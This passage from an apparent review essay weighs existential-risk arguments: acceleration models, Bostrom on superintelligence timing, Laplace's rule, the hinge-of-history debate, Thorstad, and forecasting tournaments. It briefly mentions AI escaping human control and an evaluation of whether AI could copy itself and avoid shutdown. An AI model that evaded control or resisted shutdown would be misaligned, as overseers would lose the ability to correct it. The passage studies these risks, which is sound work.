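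Suppose humanity has five centuries left, worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 units of well-being, for a total of 15. Now suppose it jumps ahead by a century's worth of progress. If an outside event wipes humanity out on a fixed date, the five centuries are worth 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, for a total of 20. But if humanity destroys itself on reaching a certain level of technology, the end also comes a century sooner. That leaves centuries worth 2, 3, 4 and 5, for a total of 14, because the acceleration has only removed the first century.

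If catastrophe is inevitable, Trammell and Aschenbrenner are right that acceleration cannot make it more likely, but acceleration can still make it happen earlier, which a focus on lasting survival can hide. They mention in their paper that acceleration can shorten civilisation's life expectancy when $\gamma$ is below 1. They also credit Ord with noticing their main point, that passing through a dangerous period faster can lower the risk.

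Ord does not claim to know which kind of ending is more likely. He argues that so much depends on the answer that we cannot assume general progress is good, and that it may be better to try to influence which kinds of progress come first, as in differential development.

### Bostrom on people who are alive now

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) examines when launching a superintelligent AI would be best for the people now alive, whereas almost everyone else in this debate compares the possible futures of the species. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks such a system might cure most of the diseases that kill them, including ageing. He thinks the decision is more like a heart patient's choice about a dangerous operation than like Russian roulette, because refusing the operation is also likely to be fatal.

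He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live for about another 1,400 years. Launching at once with a probability $p$ of killing everyone then increases life expectancy if

$$(1-p) \times 1400 > 40$$

which is true for any $p$ below about 97 per cent. The result depends heavily on the medical forecast. If a successful launch added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

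Waiting is worthwhile if the added safety of the launch outweighs the deaths that occur in the meantime. Bostrom describes a simpler model by Binder (2021) that counts only the survival of humanity. In that model, the best time to launch is when the proportional yearly improvement in safety has fallen to the level of the background hazard. The table applies both approaches to an invented case in which the risk of a disastrous launch falls by a tenth of its current value each year.

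| What counts | Yearly cost of waiting | Best delay if launch risk starts at 10% | Best delay if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival of humanity | 0.01% risk of catastrophe | 44 years | 59 years |
| Survival of humanity | 0.1% risk of catastrophe | 22 years | 38 years |
| Life expectancy of people now alive | 2.5% chance of dying | None | 9 years |

In the first two rows, a higher background hazard shortens the best delay, so existing danger is a reason to move faster. But the delays are still decades long. They shrink to a few years or nothing only when the deaths of individuals count as the harm of waiting.

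Bostrom finds that the longest delays make sense when safety improves at a moderate or slow pace. If it improves very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it hardly improves, waiting gains little. He also finds that people who care less about the distant future should generally wait longer, because they place less value on a life of 1,400 years. For many combinations of assumptions, he recommends developing the technology quickly and then pausing briefly before fully deploying it, which he describes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

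Most of this depends on whom Bostrom chooses to count. He showed in 2003 that if future generations count equally, even a very long delay can be right if it lowers existential risk, but here he leaves that perspective for later work. The calculation doesn't show how someone who cares about both people alive now and future generations should weigh them against each other.

It also gives existing weapons very little importance. If they raised the yearly risk of a worldwide catastrophe from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, the calculation would barely change, because it already gives people a 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year from other causes. Bostrom's case for moving quickly is based on ageing and disease, and it would be almost as strong if those weapons had never been built.

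## How risk theorists judge whether the present is different

How fast technology should change depends partly on how dangerous the present is, and informed people's estimates of that danger differ by a factor of ten or more. Much of the gap comes from their methods. People who count the upheavals humanity has survived usually reach a different estimate from those who examine each new danger separately.

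### Counting the upheavals humanity has survived

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule in the eighteenth century for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. Suppose people have run a risk $n$ times without disaster, and each trial carries the same unknown chance $p$ of disaster. Before the first trial, Laplace treats every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The chance of surviving $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$, so a longer record makes high values of $p$ less plausible. Averaging $p$ with those weights gives the chance of disaster in the next trial:

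$$\frac{\int_0^1 p(1-p)^n \, dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^n \, dp} = \frac{1}{n+2}$$

If we count fire, writing and industrialisation as three great transitions that humanity has survived, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1 in 5 chance of failing the next. Someone who sees the same history as a list of a hundred important technologies, with AI as the next entry, gets 1 in 102, or about 1 per cent.

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Any event belongs to many classes, and Laplace's rule doesn't say which one to count.

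| What counts as a trial | Survived so far | Chance of disaster in the next one |
|---|---|---|
| Great transitions | 3 | 1 in 5 |
| Important technologies | 100 | 1 in 102 |
| Years with nuclear weapons | 81 | 1 in 83 |
| Centuries of *Homo sapiens* | 2,000 | 1 in 2,002 |

The last two rows give different forecasts for the next hundred years. Counting years with nuclear weapons gives a 55 per cent chance of disaster, while counting centuries of human existence gives 0.05 per cent.

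With only three transitions, the answer depends mostly on Laplace's starting assumption that, before any evidence, the chance of disaster is one half. The longer list is weak because most important technologies, such as the printing press and the refrigerator, could never have killed everyone, so surviving them reveals little about one that could. A list limited to technologies built for mass killing might contain only nuclear and biological weapons, and the rule would then give a 1 in 4 chance of disaster.

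### Why only survivors can count

A species that fails a transition leaves nobody to record the failure. If 1,000 inhabited worlds each face three transitions, about 125 survive all three when each transition carries a 50 per cent chance of extinction, and about 970 survive when the chance is 1 per cent. The survivors in both cases count three successes and no failures, so Laplace's rule gives them all a 20 per cent chance of disaster at the next transition, whether the true chance is 50 per cent or 1 per cent.

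Snyder-Beattie and colleagues could largely avoid this problem for natural risks, because a species in a dangerous world would probably find that it had existed for only a short time. The number of past transitions can't be used in the same way, because anyone able to ask how dangerous AI is must already have been through the transitions to writing and industry.

Survivors have other evidence. Some disasters kill many people but leave witnesses, so if great transitions often came close to killing everyone, there should be traces of near-extinctions. No one has found such traces from fire, writing or steam. Some philosophers also treat their own existence as evidence of safety, because safe worlds contain more people who could ask the question. In the example, nearly eight times as many worlds survive in the safe case, so these philosophers would lean towards it. This principle, the self-indication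 assumption, is controversial.

### Sagan and Parfit on a time of perils

The best-known claims that the present is exceptional came with little argument. In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), Carl Sagan imagined that on many planets intelligent life might discover science, quickly gain the power to alter its world, and then either limit that power or perish. He called the dangerous stage the time of perils. Nobody knows of another planet where this has happened, so the passage describes only a possibility.

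Derek Parfit wrote in 1984 that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history, and in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history". MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, notes that Parfit's written work asserts this without arguing for it. Parfit did give one argument in a talk in Oxford in 2015. He said that the period before people settle other planets is the most dangerous, because several dangers, such as a very large asteroid, could end human history while everyone lives on one planet. He thought the present exceptional even though, as he added in the talk, nuclear war was probably not one of those dangers.

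The present differs from the eras of fire and steam if the risk is higher now than it was then, whether or not it later falls.

### Ord's estimates

Toby Ord put numbers on the dangers in *The Precipice*. They are his estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe over the hundred years from 2020:

| Source of risk | Chance |
|---|---|
| All natural risks, mainly very large volcanic eruptions | 1 in 10,000 |
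| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| AI whose goals conflict with humanity's | 1 in 10 |
| Dangers nobody has foreseen | 1 in 30 |
| Other man-made dangers, such as lasting tyranny | 1 in 50 |
| Total | 1 in 6 |

The natural figure is based on data, including the geological record and how long humans have survived. Ord reached the man-made figures by judgement, weighing the evidence and arguments for each danger and allowing for the efforts he expected people to make against it. He warned that his numbers could easily be wrong by a factor of three. He has explained the AI figure as roughly a 50 per cent chance that people build AI more capable than themselves this century, multiplied by a 20 per cent chance that this then ends in catastrophe. He puts the risk for the whole twentieth century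 at about 1 in 100.

On these figures, the present century is about 17 times as dangerous as the last one and about 1,700 times as dangerous as a century with only natural risks. Nuclear war contributes only about 0.5 per cent of the sum of the man-made risks, while AI contributes more than 50 per cent. Even with great-power war counted as a risk factor, his case for an exceptional present is mostly about technologies that were still under development when he wrote, and it would largely hold even if nobody had ever built a nuclear weapon.

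Other published estimates are also high. Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023) mentions one that gives civilisation a 1 in 2 chance of collapsing this century, and another, from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, of nearly 1 in 5. Harris traces a figure of 19 per cent for human extinction to the institute's 2008 survey of participants in an Oxford conference on global catastrophes. People who attend such a conference are probably more worried than most, so the survey is weak support for Ord's total.

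### MacAskill's argument from low prior probability

William MacAskill objects that it would be an astonishing coincidence if people alive today were among the most influential of the astronomical number who will ever live. He calls a time influential if a person living then can do a great deal of expected good by spending resources directly instead of investing them for later.

He begins with the principle that people who know nothing else about their position should reason as if they were a random pick from everyone who ever lives. For example, a random Scot's chance of being among the 100 funniest people in Scotland is 100 in 5.4 million. If 100 trillion people are still to come, a random person's chance of being among the million most influential is 1 in 100 million.

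Raising that to 1 in 10 would take evidence about ten million times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. That ratio is about 3 for a clinical trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance, and statisticians call a ratio of 100 decisive. The arguments for a time of perils are informal and mostly concern events that have not happened. MacAskill thinks these arguments cannot be anywhere near strong enough.

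He also finds the claim suspicious. If a supposedly shuffled pack of cards were in perfect order, anyone would conclude that nobody had really shuffled it. Likewise, people who seem to be living at the most important time in history should suspect a mistake in their reasoning, since current events are vivid and people who want action on extinction have a motive to exaggerate the danger. The Qin minister Li Si, for example, urged his ruler to conquer the other Chinese states because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". Qin unified China in 221 BC, so the moment did matter, but few people would now call it the most important in 10,000 ages.

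MacAskill grants that the present is unusual in some ways, including that humanity lives on one planet and its economy is growing at a rate that cannot last. If it grew by 2 per cent a year for 10,000 years, output would reach 10¹⁹ times today's world economy for every atom in the galaxy. He considers rapid growth the strongest argument against his view, because a society that invents quickly is more likely to come across a decisive technology in any given century. But growth could remain fast for several centuries, so the argument does not single out this century. In an earlier version of the essay, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), he put the chance that this is the most influential time at between 0.1 and 1 per cent, and called that range "very made-up and very unstable".

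### Replies to the low prior

In the comments on MacAskill's 2019 essay, Ord argued that a decisive event should be more likely in early centuries, since an extinction, or a permanent takeover by one set of values, prevents any later event of the same kind. Laplace's rule gives early centuries a higher chance in this way. Applied to centuries, it gives a 1 in 2,002 chance of a decisive event in the next one. Ord prefers to count lives, because about a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, and that gives about 1 in 20. With a different starting assumption, which he slightly prefers, both chances are about half as large. Even 1 in 40, the lower figure from counting lives, is 2,500 times the 1 in 100,000 given in MacAskill's essay.

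MacAskill replied that Ord's result depends on when the counting starts. If it starts with the genus *Homo*, about 20,000 centuries ago, Laplace's rule gives 1 in 20,002 for the next century. If it starts with Britain's industrial revolution, the rule gives about 1 in 5. He also pointed out that under the rule, the first person who ever lived would have had a 50 per cent chance of being the strongest person ever, however many people were still to come. Ord answered that he uses the rule only where one event rules out later ones, or where nobody knows how many people will follow. This answers the objection about the strongest person but not the one about the start date.

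A commenter in the same discussion tested MacAskill's method against history. If every period were equally likely to be special, a journey to the Moon within humanity's first million years would have been almost impossible. The Moon landing therefore counts heavily against the assumption that importance is spread evenly over time.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Thoughts on whether we're living at the most influential time in history* that the surprising thing is being alive so early. If humanity has a vast future, people today are among the first hundred billion or so of trillions of humans. Given that coincidence, it is not much more surprising that an early period is dangerous, since a small population on one planet is easier to wipe out than one spread across many stars. By his rough estimate, living in the most decisive century is only ten times as surprising as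 living this early.

Mogensen (2022) gives the most damaging reply to MacAskill's arithmetic in *The hinge of history hypothesis*. MacAskill assumes that humanity will survive to have a vast future, whereas Parfit called the present a hinge because survival is in doubt. Mogensen lets the number of people still to come be uncertain. If $N$ is that number in millions, the chance of being among the million most influential is the average of $1/N$ over the possible futures, which can be far larger than 1 divided by the average of $N$. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last, that possibility alone contributes 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000. By comparison, MacAskill's figure would be 1 in a million trillion if there were a trillion trillion people to come.

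The chance is still only 1 in 77,000 because it applies to individuals, and most people in the last generation would not be among its most influential million. But the assumption behind it implies a 10 per cent chance that nobody lives after the present generation. The calculation cannot rule out a high risk of extinction, because that risk is one of its inputs.

MacAskill also makes an argument from the growth of knowledge that does not depend on priors. An educated European in 1600 knew nothing of most existential risks and could have done little about them, so they would have done better to pass their money on to people today. Knowledge is still growing, so people in the future should be even more influential than we are. Mogensen thinks the line between spending and investing is too unclear to support this argument. For example, MacAskill seems to count persuading people to adopt better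 values as investing in one passage and as direct spending in another.

MacAskill doubts that we live at the hinge of history, but he thinks people today are more influential than anyone in 1600 or 1920. Influence is also different from danger, since a century could be very dangerous even if nobody living in it knew how to help. Someone can therefore doubt that this is the hinge of history and still believe that rapid change is more dangerous now than in the age of steam.

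MacAskill has since largely changed his mind. In a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that people who studied how a particular trend worked had made better predictions than people who expected the world to carry on as usual. His examples were the early spread of COVID-19, the arrival of vaccines, solar power and AI. He also argued that AI can go from a tiny share of the economy to a large one only once, which makes the next five to ten years unusual. He acknowledged that his comparison was informal and that experienced forecasters do not share many of his views. None of his examples concerned extinction, so they are better evidence that change will be fast than that it will lead to extinction.

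### Thorstad on what happens after the danger

David Thorstad asks what follows if the risk really is high. In *High risk, low reward* he argues that high risk makes it less valuable to prevent a catastrophe, unless the risk later falls a long way. In the simplest model that Harris summarises, every century is worth the same amount $v$ and carries the same chance $r$ of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

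$$v \, \frac{1-r}{r}$$

*High risk, low reward* uses a risk of 20 per cent a century to represent pessimism. At that level, the future is worth 4 centuries, and halving the risk for this century alone raises that to 4.5. If the risk is 2 per cent, halving it for this century raises the value from 49 to 49.5. The gain is no larger at the higher risk because, in this model, people who survive one dangerous century face another.

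Reducing risk now is far more valuable if the present is a "time of perils", a dangerous period followed by lasting safety. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent this century and 0.01 per cent in every later one. The expected value of the future is then 8,000 centuries, and cutting this century's risk by one percentage point adds 100. If the risk stays at 20 per cent in every century, the same cut adds only a twentieth of a century. The difference comes from assuming that safety will follow, and a high risk today is no evidence that it will.

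Thorstad is unconvinced by arguments that the risk will later fall. Besides the Kuznets curve, he considers the hope that humanity's wisdom will catch up with its power. Countries might learn to act for everyone's benefit, but some already have a large stake in global safety, because they contain about 15 per cent of the world's people, and they still leave the risk high. Governments might also come to care more about future generations, but he doubts they will ever be much more patient than their voters. Settling other planets would help against asteroids but much less against engineered diseases or hostile AI. MacAskill agrees about the limits of settlement, and puts the yearly chance of a large asteroid impact at only about 1 in 100 million.

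Commenters on Harris's summary complained that Thorstad sets aside what many people consider the best argument, that a well-behaved superintelligent AI could manage every other danger. Thorstad says in a footnote that the argument is too complicated for one paper. Another commenter, Wei Dai, asked what could plausibly keep the risk at 10 per cent a century forever. He argued that once people had invented everything they could, new technologies would stop surprising them, and they could build defences against all the known threats. He guessed that there was a 20 per cent chance of some threat that had no affordable defence. Gerald Monroe had suggested earlier that advanced AI could itself pose a lasting risk, since it might escape human control in any century.

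Even if the risk is constant, it might be low. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who thinks that Stern's figure of 0.1 per cent a year is at least ten times too high. Suppose 0.1 and 0.01 per cent are equally credible. The chance of surviving 5,000 years is 0.7 per cent at the higher rate and 61 per cent at the lower. The average is 31 per cent, the same as for a constant rate of 0.024 per cent. Over long periods, the average depends mostly on the lower rate, because nearly all of the chance of survival comes from the possibility that it is correct.

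This dispute does little to settle whether the present is more dangerous than the past, because Thorstad starts by assuming that present risk is high.

### What forecasters expect

The largest attempt to collect careful estimates is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 specialists, mostly in AI, biology, nuclear weapons and existential risk, and 89 forecasters who had done well in earlier tournaments on politics and economics. The table gives median estimates for events by 2100. A catastrophe means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people are left alive.

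| Cause | Catastrophe: specialists | Catastrophe: forecasters | Extinction: specialists | Extinction: forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 20% | 9% | 6% | 1% |
| AI | 12% | 2% | 3% | 0.4% |
| Nuclear weapons | 8% | 4% | 0.55% | 0.07% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3% | 0.8% | 1% | 0.01% |

The specialists' and forecasters' estimates differ by a factor of two to six for catastrophes, but by as much as a factor of a hundred for extinction. The specialists know more about how each disaster might happen, but they may also have entered their fields because they were already worried. About 42 per cent had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes existential risk very seriously, compared with 9 per cent of the forecasters. The forecasters had proved their skill on questions that were settled within a year or two and usually had plenty of precedents, but nobody knows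 whether that skill carries over to an event that has never happened.

Both groups nevertheless think the present is more dangerous than the distant past. Spread evenly over 78 years, the forecasters' 1 per cent is about 1 in 7,800 a year, nearly twice the most cautious bound on natural extinction risk. The specialists' 6 per cent is about 11 times that bound.

### What happened when the groups argued

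Participants first made their forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams, initially within their own group and later with the other group. They could win money for persuasive arguments and accurate forecasts. Because a correct forecast of human extinction could never be rewarded, the organisers also rewarded people for predicting others' answers. After four months, neither group had changed the other's views much, and their forecasts about AI still differed by a factor of about eight.

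The institute tried again in 2023 with 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 who were not. They spent eight weeks reading, talking to experts and looking for the source of their disagreement. The worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1 to 0.12 per cent. The groups also looked for events before 2030 that would bring their estimates closer together, such as independent evaluators finding that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The best one they found would have closed only about 5 per cent of the gap.

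The sceptics and the worried group were much closer about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance of a very bad outcome connected with AI over the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40 per cent. These outcomes included some that fall short of extinction. Much of the dispute was therefore about how quickly AI would become powerful and how much time people would have to adapt.

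By 2025 the institute could check some of the tournament's short-term predictions. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI. The forecasters had given AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists had given it 8.6 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. This is a reason to distrust the forecasters on the speed of AI, but not necessarily on extinction. Across all the questions the institute could check, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people who expected high existential risk did no better or worse than people who expected little.

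### Choosing historical analogies

People can choose an analogy to suit their conclusion as easily as they can choose a reference class. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Robert Kennedy and Curtis LeMay, the head of the US Air Force, each used a precedent to condemn an option he already opposed. Robert Kennedy compared a surprise air strike on Cuba to Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor, and LeMay told the president that a blockade would be almost as bad as the appeasement of Hitler at Munich.

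In his 2019 essay, MacAskill listed inventions whose dangers people had exaggerated, including the bicycle, the train and genetically modified crops. He called these examples anecdotes and asked for a systematic study of how often people overreact. A pessimist could reply with leaded petrol, asbestos and the gases that damaged the ozone layer, all of which people used for decades before they accepted the harm. Both lists rely on hindsight, and neither could include a technology that killed everyone.

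A comparison between past and present is stronger evidence if the two cases share the features that would cause the harm, and if researchers choose those features before looking at the outcomes. For a danger to the whole species, these features include how far a single failure can spread, how quickly the technology becomes capable of its worst harm, and whether people can learn from small failures first.

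| Feature | Fire | Industrialisation | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach of one failure | A city at most | Several continents, in the world wars | Possibly every country, through famine |
| Time from first use to worst harm possible | Hundreds of thousands of years | Roughly 150 to 200 years | Under 20 years |
| Who can cause the worst harm | Almost anyone | Large states | Nine governments |
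| Learning from failure | Countless small fires | Accidents, slumps and wars | Tests and near misses, but no full-scale war |
| Spreads by itself | Yes | No | No |

A cheap method of engineering viruses would not fit any of these columns. Like fire, a virus spreads by itself, and many people might be able to make one, but its effects could be as widespread as those of a nuclear war. Optimists who cite only fire overlook how far the harm could spread, while pessimists who cite only nuclear weapons overlook how the need for uranium and plutonium has kept the number of nuclear powers small.

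Advocates on both sides of the AI debate choose their precedents selectively in this way. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the slow electrification of factories, which is a good precedent for how companies adopt a tool but a poor one for how attackers use it. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction is modeled on nuclear deterrence, which fits the rivalry between states but fits the technology less well, because software is easier to copy than missiles.

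The closest precedents for the claim about existing weapons are the few technologies that arrived when rival states could already devastate each other, and their effects differed. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957 on a long-range missile, and the fear of falling behind helped persuade the United States to place missiles in Italy and Turkey. The missiles in Turkey were among the Soviet leader's reasons for sending missiles to Cuba in 1962. From 1970, missiles with several warheads made striking first more attractive, since one missile could destroy several others on the ground. But reconnaissance satellites let each side count the other's launchers, which made the 1972 arms limits possible. Laplace's rule would give a 1 in 5 chance of disaster for the next such technology, the same as for the three great transitions and based on just as little evidence. The cases are more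 informative, because they show that a new technology can bring armed rivals closer to a crisis within five years, or help them avoid one.
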